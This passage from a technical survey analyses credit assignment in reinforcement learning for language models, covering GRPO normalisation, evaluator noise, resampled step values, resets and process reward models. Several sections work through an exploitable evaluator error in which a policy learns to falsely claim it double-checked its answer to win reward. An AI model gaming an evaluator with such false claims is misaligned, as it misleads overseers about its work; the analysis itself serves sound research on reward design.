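Suppose the model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty (a coin toss) and ends up getting 10% of its verdicts wrong, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the step labels leave 0.1 bits unexplained, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the model can find it.

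The experiments are stronger evidence. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions labelled only right or wrong. The instruction-following version improved from 63.8 to 77.7. Two other methods started from the instruction-following version and learned step scores from final labels, without written reasoning. They reached only 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions, so the labels alone don't explain the gain. The models could already judge many steps, and this training may have made them do so more reliably.

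The bound also identifies three conditions under which the effect should weaken:

- The model can guess the verdict from superficial features, so it has no need to check the steps.
- Training fails to make the verdicts accurate.
- The correctness of the steps only loosely determines the outcome.

Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to write useful step-by-step checks. Average accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models on records of agents using tools, where the link between steps and outcomes is often looser.

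### Counting the bits in a score

A different argument ignores how steps combine and counts the information in the score. If a policy succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail score carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits per token in a 10,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.0000081 |

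The formula is symmetrical, so a policy that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.081 bits.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares these amounts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict every token of existing text. It estimates that each pre-training token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of training, while a reasoning response of more than 10,000 tokens provides at most 1 bit in total. It guesses that long agent tasks take a million tokens per episode. Overall, it estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

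The success rate matters as well as the length. Suppose the right answer is one token out of 100,000 and the policy guesses at random. Showing it the answer provides about 16.6 bits, while marking its guess right or wrong provides about 0.0002 bits on average. At a success rate of 50%, both provide 1 bit. This is one reason to start reinforcement learning from a policy that already succeeds fairly often and to raise the difficulty gradually.

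The same calculation applies to the hidden sequence. Its twenty two-way choices contain 20 bits, and a random attempt provides about 0.00002 bits, so finding the sequence takes about a million attempts, consistent with the 2^H bound.

Yet reinforcement learning has clearly improved language models. One explanation is that the few bits in a score concern the task itself, while many of the bits in pre-training concern wording that has no effect on success. A pre-trained model may also need only a small change to solve a task, which takes far fewer bits than learning a language from scratch. The Oxford Martin essay also acknowledges that some bits are more valuable than others, and notes that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit. It predicts that the shortage of bits will limit the breadth of what models learn more than their depth in the tasks they train on.

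This explanation accounts for why a small amount of information can be useful, but it doesn't remove the aliased credit from each token's update.

### From data requirements to training algorithms

These results describe how much data a learner needs in principle, but GRPO differs greatly from the learners in the theorems. It doesn't search through candidate reward functions or fit step rewards to totals, and it normally discards responses after a few updates. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between whole-response and step-by-step scoring probably comes from the algorithms. If so, GRPO could be using whole-response scores inefficiently even if they are sufficient in principle.

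The lower bounds show that hard problems exist, but not that ordinary mathematics or programming tasks are among them. Pre-trained policies also don't search at random.

A polynomial guarantee may be useless in practice. If each token counts as a step, H³ for a 10,000-token response is 10¹², more episodes than any training run could generate.

The theorems for totals also assume that the scores are right on average for each episode, which rules out mistakes the evaluator makes every time.

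## Theory: how a small evaluator error can dominate an update

An evaluator error of a given size does little harm when responses differ widely in quality and the policy often succeeds, but it can determine the whole update when successes are rare or the responses are almost equally good.

### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

If the checker wrongly rejects one of the right responses in the earlier group of two right and six wrong, the scores become one 1 and seven 0s, so μ falls to 0.125 and σ to 0.331. The table also gives the advantages when the checker instead accepts one of the wrong responses.

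| Response | No mistake | Checker rejects A | Checker accepts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.73 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| B (right) | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| C (wrong) | −0.58 | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Each of the other five (wrong) | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

When the checker rejects A, all 10,000 of A's tokens become less likely. B's multiplier rises by half, so the update reinforces everything in B more strongly. The advantages of the six wrong responses change too, so one verdict alters the multiplier on all 80,000 tokens. The correlation between the correct advantages and the computed ones falls from 1 to 0.65. If the checker instead accepts C, the correlation falls to 0.75. An evaluator that errs at random on 2% of responses makes at least one mistake in about 15% of groups of eight.

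The damage is greater in a group that should produce no update. If all eight responses are wrong and the checker accepts one, every token of that response gets an advantage of +2.65, and the group has no correct response to offset the error. In a group of G responses, GRPO gives a single rewarded response an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 7.9 for groups of 64. Without the division by σ, the advantage would stay below 1.

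### When right answers are rare

Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and the evaluator accepts 2% of wrong responses but never rejects a right one. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The evaluator rewards all 100 right responses and 198 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rewarded responses are wrong.

False negatives would matter much less here, since a 2% rate would reject only two of the 100 successes. For a policy that is right 99% of the time, false negatives matter much more than false positives. With 2% false negatives, about two thirds of the responses the evaluator rejects are right.

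Even with twice as many false rewards as true ones, the average update can still point in the right direction. Let z be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right, a right response scores 1 − β on average and a wrong one scores α. Both cases fit one formula:

average score = α + (1 − α − β) × z = α + J × z

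The α at the front is the same for every response, so it acts as a baseline and has no effect on the average update. The other term is the true score multiplied by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. In the example J is 0.98, so the average update keeps its direction and shrinks by 2%. At J = 0 the scores would contain no information, and a negative J would make right answers less likely on average.

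For a single prompt, GRPO's division by σ doesn't change this conclusion, because a response's expected advantage still depends only on whether the response is correct.

The errors also add noise. A score of 0 or 1 with average p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 without errors and 0.0289 when the evaluator rewards 2.98% of responses. The variance is 2.9 times as large, and dividing this ratio by J² shows that the same precision requires about three times as many responses. Experiments that add random errors to a reliable evaluator can test this prediction.

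The cancellation fails when errors depend on a feature of the response. Suppose one response in ten, right or wrong, ends by claiming to have double-checked the answer. The evaluator accepts 20% of the wrong responses that make this claim and no other wrong responses. The overall false-positive rate is still 2% and J is 0.98, but making the claim now raises the average score from 1% to 20.8%.

For a two-way choice, the average push towards one option is proportional to q(1 − q) times the difference it makes to the score, where q is the probability of choosing it. For the claim, this product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.198, or 0.0178. If being right also depended on one choice that the policy makes 1% of the time, the product for that choice would be 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.0097. Training would therefore push the policy towards the claim almost twice as hard as towards the right answer. If the policy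 ends up making the claim every time and is still right 1% of the time, the evaluator will reward 20.8% of its responses, and 95% of those will be wrong.

This is an exploitable error, a false positive with a trigger that the policy can learn to produce. Sampling more responses doesn't correct it, and the overall error rate doesn't distinguish it from random errors, because the rate is 2% in both cases.

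### Near ties

Reward models and language-model judges usually give graded scores, so their errors are often small shifts in the score rather than wrong verdicts. These shifts matter most in a near tie, when the true quality of the responses in a group differs by less than the evaluator's typical error.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which amplifies evaluator error when the scores are nearly tied. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group with scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 to one with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviations are 0.041 and 0.41, so both groups get advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the evaluator will put two responses in the wrong order 24% of the time when their true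 gap is 0.05, but almost never when it is 0.5.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give a general account of this. They write each score as true quality plus noise with variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly the variance of true quality plus τ². Dividing by σ brings every group's total to 1, however much of it is noise. Here are two groups scored by the same evaluator:

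| | Near tie | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of evaluator error (τ) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Variance of scores without division | 0.0125 | 0.26 |
| Variance of advantages after division | 1 | 1 |
| Share of variance due to noise | 80% | 4% |

If a batch consists of these two groups, noise makes up 7% of the total variance without the division and 42% with it.

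Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chats, with a reward model scoring eight responses to each prompt. They compared training with and without the division for three kinds of reward: the plain reward-model score, and that score multiplied by a measure of how much a response differs from others in its group, either in its four-word sequences or in its meaning. Their method, DARLING, uses the meaning-based reward without the division.

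| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, with → without division | ArenaHard creative writing, with → without | Distinct answers per prompt, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Times difference in wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Times difference in meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Dropping the division improved eight of these nine results. The ninth fell by 0.9 points, well within that test's uncertainty of three to four points. The gains fit the noise explanation but don't prove it, because dropping the division also gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely, whatever the reason for the spread.

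Li, Zhang and colleagues report that dividing by σ made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong checks. A result in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. In a group of eight responses scored 0 or 1, σ is 0.331 if one response succeeds and 0.5 if four do. Among groups whose scores are not all the same, dividing by σ can therefore change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. Graded scores have no such limit, because σ can be as small as the gaps between scores.

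Weng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model and graded scores from a language-model judge. Instead of dividing by σ, they multiplied each response's difference from the group average by 6, which keeps typical advantages about as large as before. The two example groups then get advantages of up to ±0.3 and ±3. The two runs started out alike, but the run without the division later improved faster and peaked higher, in both training reward and a separate instruction-following test. This is weaker evidence than the DARLING ablation because it was a single diagnostic comparison and used a different judge from their main experiments.

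Weng and colleagues also measured how often noise reverses an update. They took 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and scored every group ten times. The sign of a response's advantage changed between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that checked explicit requirements, such as length or required words, reduced this to 11.8%.

### A case where the source of the noise is known

Li, Jiang and colleagues study models that recommend films, books or music in reply to requests on Reddit. In the film data, about five people answer each request on average, and most suggested titles are named by only one person. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, samples one of these people for each training example and rewards a generated list only for the titles this person named. It scores each position in the list separately, so credit diffuses over a single title instead of the whole response.

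The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of groups, none of the eight lists matched the chosen person's suggestions, so all eight scored zero. The disagreement between people is legitimate, but drawing one person at random affects the update the same way random evaluator error does.

Rewarding a list for any title that anyone had suggested cut the share of groups without a signal to 12.4%. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the new method needed between 25% and 53% of the training steps to match the score the old one reached after 2,000 steps. When both methods trained until neither improved, their final results were much closer. We would expect this if the noise mainly slows learning.

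An alternative is to average the scores over everyone who replied, so a title named by one of 40 people scores 1/40. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that this removes variance without changing the average update, as long as the scale of the advantages is fixed. But if training divides the advantages by each group's σ, one person's vote can count as much as a unanimous vote. If one list in a group of eight scores 1/40 and the others score 0, σ is 0.0083 and that list's advantage is +2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the title.

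In practice, training with the averaged score and per-group division diverged in one run, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With added controls on list length, training was stable on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the averaged score did about as well as the any-title reward. The proof describes a worst case that ordinary training may not approach.

### As the policy settles its choices

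Training itself can create near ties, because a policy that improves makes more of its choices in the same way every time. The T-choices example shows the effect once the evaluator's score contains an error e with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose K choices are still open, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, while the policy always makes the others the same way and a baseline removes their constant contribution. The estimate for an open choice is then

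1 + cₜ × (sum of the other K − 1 open choices) + cₜ × e

The effect estimate from a single response has variance K + 99, of which K − 1 comes from the aliased credit and 100 from the evaluator. An effect of 1 is therefore two standard errors from zero after 4(K + 99) responses.

| Choices still open | Responses needed, exact evaluator | Responses needed, noisy evaluator | Share of noise due to the evaluator |
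|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39,996 | 40,396 | 1% |
| 100 | 396 | 796 | 50% |
| 25 | 96 | 496 | 81% |
| 5 | 16 | 416 | 96% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in every row. Early in training, its error is tiny compared with the noise from credit diffusion, but later, when few choices remain open, the same error makes up nearly all the noise. Dividing by σ then keeps the updates at full size. An evaluator error of 10 changes an advantage by about 0.1 when 10,000 choices are open and by about 0.9 when 25 are open.

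Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove two related bounds. The average gradient for a prompt is at most the standard deviation of its scores times the typical size of the gradient of a response's log-probability. So when the scores barely differ, the signal must be weak. The other bound concerns the ratio of signal to noise in an update from G responses:

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G × (standard deviation of observed scores) / (standard deviation of evaluator noise)

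They conclude that noise dominates when the scores vary little compared with the evaluator's noise. But the observed scores include that noise, so their standard deviation can't be smaller than the noise's, and the bound can't fall below √G. With 16 responses of identical quality, for example, the bound allows a ratio of 4, while the true ratio is zero. The same proof works with the standard deviation of true quality in the numerator, since random errors contribute nothing to the average gradient. The bound is then zero for the identical responses, as it should be, and 2 for the near tie in the table above with G = 16.

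Wang and colleagues also show that when updates carry no signal, are independent and average zero, the mean squared distance of the parameters from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates. After 100 such updates, the parameters have typically moved ten times the length of a single update, in a random direction.

Their experiments use language models as agents in tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They sorted prompts by the variance of their scores and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts. In order from highest variance to lowest, the models solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of puzzles. Training on either of the top two quarters clearly worked better than training on either of the bottom two, though the lowest quarter did no worse than the one above it.

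These results give little direct evidence about evaluator error, since Sokoban scores are exact. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor learning to other parts of the training objective, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model. These parts apply with equal strength to every prompt, so they dominate the update when the signal from the scores is weak.

### Why an accurate evaluator can teach slowly

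Low variance slows learning even when the evaluator ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model that scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in the right order has perfect accuracy, but its scores barely differ.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores for the starting policy's responses. If V falls to a thousandth of its value, this lower bound rises tenfold. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out a slow start followed by rapid improvement. They do this by showing that the gradient can grow only slowly when V is small.

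A second theorem shows that an inaccurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one. For any starting policy, true quality rises arbitrarily slowly with some perfectly accurate reward model, and faster with another model whose accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses. That is the share of pairs that include any one response, so a model could rank one excellent response above all the others, get every other pair wrong, and still raise quality quickly, provided it scores that response well above what the policy usually writes.

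The theorems assume exact gradients and extremely small steps. The theorem on inaccurate reward models also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each complete response separately. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some experiments, training on a proxy reward model with more variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

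This result complicates the case against dividing by σ. Enlarging small differences between scores counteracts the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe if the differences are real, but does the damage that Li, Zhang and colleagues describe if they are mostly noise. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but scoring the same responses several times gives an estimate of the random noise.

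### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Subtracting the group average without dividing by σ is the simplest remedy for near ties, and the DARLING ablation is the best evidence for it. Omitting the division helps much less with right-or-wrong scores, where dividing by σ changes relative weights only moderately in small groups. In large groups, omitting it can still limit the weight of a single false positive.

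Batch-level scaling divides every group's advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so groups with nearly tied scores keep their small advantages. The evidence for it is mixed. When Li, Jiang and colleagues used one person's suggestions at a time, batch-level scaling did better than per-group scaling in four of ten settings and worse in six, with differences ranging from a gain of 0.35 points to a loss of 1.2. These were 0/1 scores, so large gains were unlikely. But per-group scaling also did better with averaged scores on the smallest Qwen model, where the theory favours a shared scale.

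Another option is to drop groups whose scores barely vary. Wang and colleagues rank prompts by score variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. This raised the average peak success rate in all 11 combinations of algorithm and model tested. With GRPO, success on Sokoban rose from 12.1% to 21.1%, but success on FrozenLake, a navigation game with slippery ground, fell from 70.9% to 67.9%. Filtering helped when prompts differed greatly in variance, but mostly discarded useful data when they were all similar. The advantage also disappeared when randomness in the environment outweighed differences between the agent's choices.

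A filter of this kind uses observed variance, which includes the evaluator's errors. It removes near ties as intended if the evaluator is equally noisy on all prompts, but if the noise varies, it tends to keep the prompts where the evaluator is noisier. A filter that removes only groups whose scores are all the same also keeps a group of eight wrong responses with one false positive. In the example with 1% true success and 2% false positives, two thirds of the groups with exactly one rewarded response contain no correct response.

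If the errors are independent, averaging m judgements of each response divides the noise variance by m. With 25 open choices, four judgements per response would reduce the number of responses needed from 496 to 196, but increase the number of judgements from 496 to 784. That is worthwhile if generating a response costs much more than judging it. With 10,000 open choices, four judgements per response would reduce the number of responses needed by less than 1%.

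For right-or-wrong verdicts, a majority vote can do more. If each of three judgements independently accepts 2% of wrong responses, the majority will accept only about 0.12% of them. In the rare-success example, the share of rewarded responses that are wrong would fall from two thirds to about a tenth. But a fixed checker gives the same verdict every time, and judges built on the same model may share weaknesses. If all three judgements accept the same wrong responses because these claim to have double-checked the answer, the majority vote will accept them too.

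## Experiments that resample from the middle of a response

When a policy writes text, we can measure a step's contribution directly. We stop a response at some point, let the policy write many endings from there, and score them all. The average score estimates the value at that point, and the change in this average from before a step to after it estimates the step's true advantage.

### Testing one step

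Suppose 9 of 16 continuations succeed from the point before a step and 3 of 16 from the point after it. In the first set, the policy writes a new step each time, so the comparison is between this step and whatever the policy would normally write there. The estimated advantage is 3/16 − 9/16, or −0.375. Its standard error is

√(0.5625 × 0.4375/16 + 0.1875 × 0.8125/16) ≈ 0.158

The estimate is 2.4 standard errors below zero, so the step probably did harm. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.68 to −0.07, so the harm could have been severe or slight.

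Smaller effects take far more continuations to detect. When the success rate is near 50%, it takes about 800 continuations from each position to put a 5-percentage-point effect two standard errors from zero. An effect of 0.4 percentage points, typical of a token in the earlier 10,000-token example, would take about 125,000 from each position. Researchers therefore mostly test whole steps.

With 16 continuations per point, testing every step of a 20-step response takes 320 continuations, because the set sampled after one step also serves as the set before the next. The continuations average about half the length of the response, so together they contain as much text as 168 complete responses.

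Using the same computation to generate additional complete responses can work better than resampling from the middle. In the example with 100 independent choices, nine continuations from every point require about as much text as 455 complete responses. The resampled estimate for a typical choice has a standard error of 3.3, while the true effect is 1. The plain estimate from 455 complete responses has a standard error of 0.47, because each response provides information about all 100 choices. In real text, the effect of a step depends on what came before it, and two responses rarely pass through the same point, so only training runs can show which method is better.

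### What the comparison identifies

Zhang proves that this kind of test measures a causal effect under certain conditions. The tester must restore the same state that preceded the step, specify the alternative to compare the step with, and continue both branches under the same policy, length limit and evaluator. The average difference in scores is then an unbiased estimate of the step's effect relative to that alternative. Changing the alternative or the continuation policy changes the effect being measured. For example, a mediocre step can seem helpful when compared with a serious mistake but harmful when compared with the policy's usual choice.

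Logs of past responses can leave even the sign of the effect unknown. In Zhang's counterexample, a hidden fair coin Z comes up 0 or 1, the text before the action is always the same, the action always equals Z, and the score is always 1. The logs never show what the other action would have scored, so they fit both of these worlds:

| | Score of action 1 when Z = 0 (never observed) | Score of action 0 when Z = 1 (never observed) | Average effect of action 1 compared with action 0 |
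|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| World B | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |

Collecting more logs doesn't help, because both worlds produce identical logs. This is mainly a problem for agents, whose surroundings may contain hidden facts that the experimenter would also have to restore. For a model that only writes text, the prompt and the text so far determine nearly everything about what comes next.

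### Replica noise

Feeding a partial response back into a model doesn't restore the model's state exactly. While the model writes, the software stores intermediate results for each token. If the software later receives the same text as a new prompt, it recomputes those results, adding numbers in a different order and so rounding them differently. This shifts the probabilities slightly, which can change the choice between two almost tied tokens and all the text after it.

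Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects credit estimates on school-level word problems. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, the study compared continuations of the chosen token with continuations of the best alternative. It ran this comparison three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored state and once after feeding the text in again.

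In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote four continuations for each option. The two runs from the stored state disagreed on whether a token's credit was positive, zero or negative for 15.1% of tokens. Re-feeding the text raised the disagreement to 33.8%. These rates count only tokens with nonzero credit in at least one run. By the same count, re-feeding added between 14 and 28 percentage points across six configurations. Counting only tokens with nonzero credit in the first run reduces the gap in the main test from 18.7 points to 11.7.

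Most of the changes were to or from zero, which a single changed outcome can cause when there are only four continuations. The sign reversed in at most 6.2% of cases. The average change was close to zero, so averages over many tokens are fairly reliable, but picking out critical tokens is less so. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the tokens selected in both runs made up 68% of those selected in either, compared with 84% for the two runs from the stored state.

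Software that always adds numbers in the same order removed the disagreement at all 395 tokens tested. This is strong evidence for the rounding explanation, though it comes from one dataset and one inference program. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states, but recommends trying the other group's software first.

For training, replica noise matters much less than ordinary sampling error, which gives a standard error of up to 0.35 with four independent continuations per option. Replica noise matters more when someone claims that one particular token decided the result.

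### VinePPO

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) use resampling in a training algorithm. They split each response into steps, at line breaks for school-level problems and mostly at line breaks and punctuation for competition problems. The current policy writes nine continuations from each boundary, and the share that succeed is the value estimate. Every token in a step then gets the value after the step minus the value before it, so credit still diffuses, but only within a step. The algorithm doesn't train on the continuations.

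The rest is ordinary PPO, with settings tuned for PPO, so the two methods differ only in where they get their values, which in PPO come from the value network. To check the accuracy of both sources, Kazemnejad and colleagues generated 256 continuations from each step and treated their average score as the true value.

For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the value network's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time. Estimates from nine sampled continuations were that close 70% to 90% of the time, which is surprisingly high for so few samples. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. So most steps must have come when the policy was already nearly certain to succeed or to fail.

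The value network was even worse at comparing steps. Given five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. Yet it scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in values. A network can do that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help identify the good steps within a solution. The value network's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while the errors of the resampled estimates shrank.

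The training runs used two models that had first learned from worked solutions. Each method trained on 64 responses per question, of up to 1,024 tokens each. On the same hardware, VinePPO took longer per training step but reached PPO's best accuracy sooner:

| Model | Seconds per training step, PPO → VinePPO | Steps needed to match PPO's best | Time needed to match PPO's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, 1.1 billion parameters | 80 → 380 | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
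| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion parameters | 312 → 583 | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the larger model are consistent with each other. For the smaller model, VinePPO needed a ninth as many steps, but each took 4.75 times as long on average, which would make training only 1.9 times faster. The reported speedup of 3.0 is therefore possible only if VinePPO's early steps were much faster than its average.

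VinePPO also had the highest final accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods, with larger gaps on the harder problems. At the same accuracy on training problems, it did better on new ones. Results improved as the number of continuations per boundary rose from one to three to nine. Nine also took the least total time, because better estimates made up for slower steps.

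The VinePPO experiments are good evidence that finer credit helps and that PPO's value networks often don't provide it. The evidence against GRPO is weaker. GRPO trained on the same number of responses, but VinePPO generated many more continuations to score them, and the reported timings compare VinePPO only with PPO. The experiments don't show whether GRPO would have matched VinePPO if it had used the same amount of time to sample larger groups.

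### Training on the continuations

A policy can also learn from the continuations themselves. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, take a failed response, go back to an earlier point and generate several new endings. They compute GRPO advantages within this group and train only on the new endings, so the shared beginning gets no credit or blame. Because the beginning is the same, differences in score can only come from what followed.

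The two methods restart from different points in a response. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) restarts from a step picked at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) prompts the policy to find the first wrong step in its own response and restarts just before it.

In their theory, the choice of restart point matters because random restarts often land where there is little to gain. Let p be the share of useful points, meaning those where some available action would raise the expected score by at least a fixed amount. In the worst case, and apart from constants, a perfect guide to the useful points cuts the samples needed to p² of the original number and multiplies the guaranteed improvement per update by 1/p. If one point in ten is useful, training needs about a hundredth of the samples and the guaranteed improvement is about ten times larger. The sample count excludes the work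 of consulting the guide, and the proof covers only a single update.

In the experiments, each method used roughly eight responses per prompt. For the reset methods, these were four complete responses and four new endings. Samanta and colleagues trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten benchmarks, with three runs per method. These are five of the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with standard deviations:

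| Test | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step general knowledge) | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

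SRPO had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks with this model and on six with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. Samanta and colleagues describe RRPO as comparable to GRPO overall, but the two differed greatly on CommonsenseQA, where RRPO beat GRPO by 11.6 points with Qwen and trailed it by 15.4 with OLMo. RRPO's results on that benchmark also varied widely between runs with OLMo.

The results support choosing the restart point carefully, with some reservations. None of the three methods improved Qwen on new olympiad problems, even though it had trained on problems of that kind. This is odd if the benefit comes from correcting faulty mathematical steps. Some of the largest gains also have standard deviations of more than ten points.

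On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster and ended with a higher pass rate. The evaluation reused the 383 training problems with different unit tests, so it doesn't show how well the policy handles new problems. Samanta and colleagues also compared SRPO's restart points with the first error found by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half the restarts came at or before that error. In those cases, at least one of the four new endings was correct 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after the error and so kept it.

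### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player gets the average amount they add to the result by joining, taken over every order in which the players could join.

Shapley values differ most clearly from VinePPO's estimates when steps are redundant. Suppose a solution contains two steps and either one alone is enough to succeed. VinePPO's before-and-after comparison gives all the credit to whichever step came first, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of steps, or about a million scores for 20 steps, so practical methods have to approximate them.

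Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SSVPO*, estimate each step's contribution by rearranging the steps into alternative chains. They use these estimates as a baseline within PPO and shorten solutions by identifying steps with zero credit. They report better results than GRPO, VinePPO and several other methods across seven benchmarks, with up to 11.6% higher accuracy and up to 18.1% fewer tokens than vanilla methods. These figures don't measure the margin over VinePPO.

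Rearranging steps can also put a step before a result it uses, where it may make no sense, and the policy might never write the rearranged chain. A Shapley value can therefore be a fair division of credit without being the advantage that the policy gradient requires.

### How many steps matter

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in competition problems had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one of their examples, which asks for the vertex of a parabola, only two of eight steps had a nonzero advantage: +0.2 for deciding how to complete the square and +0.5 for carrying it out. In another example, with a five-step solution, the step containing a misunderstanding had an advantage of −0.6 and the other four had zero.

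Such numbers are hard to interpret. In a third example, two routine steps in adding a fraction to a whole number got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight. Both estimates use the continuations sampled from the point between the two steps, so an unlucky set would make the first step look bad and the second look good.

In Matteson's test with the rounding differences removed, only 106 of the 395 tokens (27%) had nonzero estimated credit, even though the test selected tokens where the model's probability was split between options. With four continuations per option, the test could miss small effects or produce nonzero credit by chance, so the true share is uncertain.

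If few steps affect the score, there is less aliased credit than in the T-choices example, but resampling every step uses most of the computation on steps that have no effect.

### Cost, the current policy and the evaluator

The experiments above with the most complete resampling used short responses. A 10,000-token response with 25 tokens per step has 400 steps. Nine continuations from each boundary would take about 18 million tokens, the same as 1,800 complete responses. Longer steps require fewer tokens but spread credit over more text. Another option is to train a process reward model on a sample of such estimates and use it to score the rest.

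On a hard problem where the policy succeeds 1% of the time, all nine continuations from a typical point will fail in 91% of cases, so most steps will get zero credit whether they helped or not.

The estimates also depend on the current policy. A promising idea gets no credit if the policy can't yet use it, and a mistake looks harmless if the policy usually corrects it. These values are right for the next small update, but they go out of date as the policy changes, so VinePPO generates new continuations at every training step.

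The same evaluator scores every continuation, so its random errors shrink a step's estimated advantage by the factor J, just as they shrink the average update.

An exploitable error does more harm. In the earlier example, the checker accepts some wrong responses because they claim to have double-checked the answer. The average score is about 3% just before that claim and 20.8% just after it, so resampling would give the claim an advantage of about 18 points. Extra continuations would only make that estimate more precise. Training would then reinforce the false claim with less noise than it would with a whole-response score.

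## Training comparisons: scoring parts against scoring the whole

Resampling from the middle of a response gives each step its own score but requires generating many extra continuations. Methods that need less compute get finer scores from models already used in training, or from one extra model. The extra model can score each step, the reward model can score unfinished text, and the policy's token probabilities can determine which tokens get more or less credit. Most papers that compare such methods with a single score per response report gains, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from finer credit because the methods also differ in other ways.

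### Process reward models

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for process reward models, which score each step of a response. People labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. The score for a complete solution was the product of the predicted probabilities that each step was correct.

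They used labels only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, the step labels therefore add nothing to a verdict of "right", since both mean every step is fine. For a wrong solution, the labels add the location of the first mistake.

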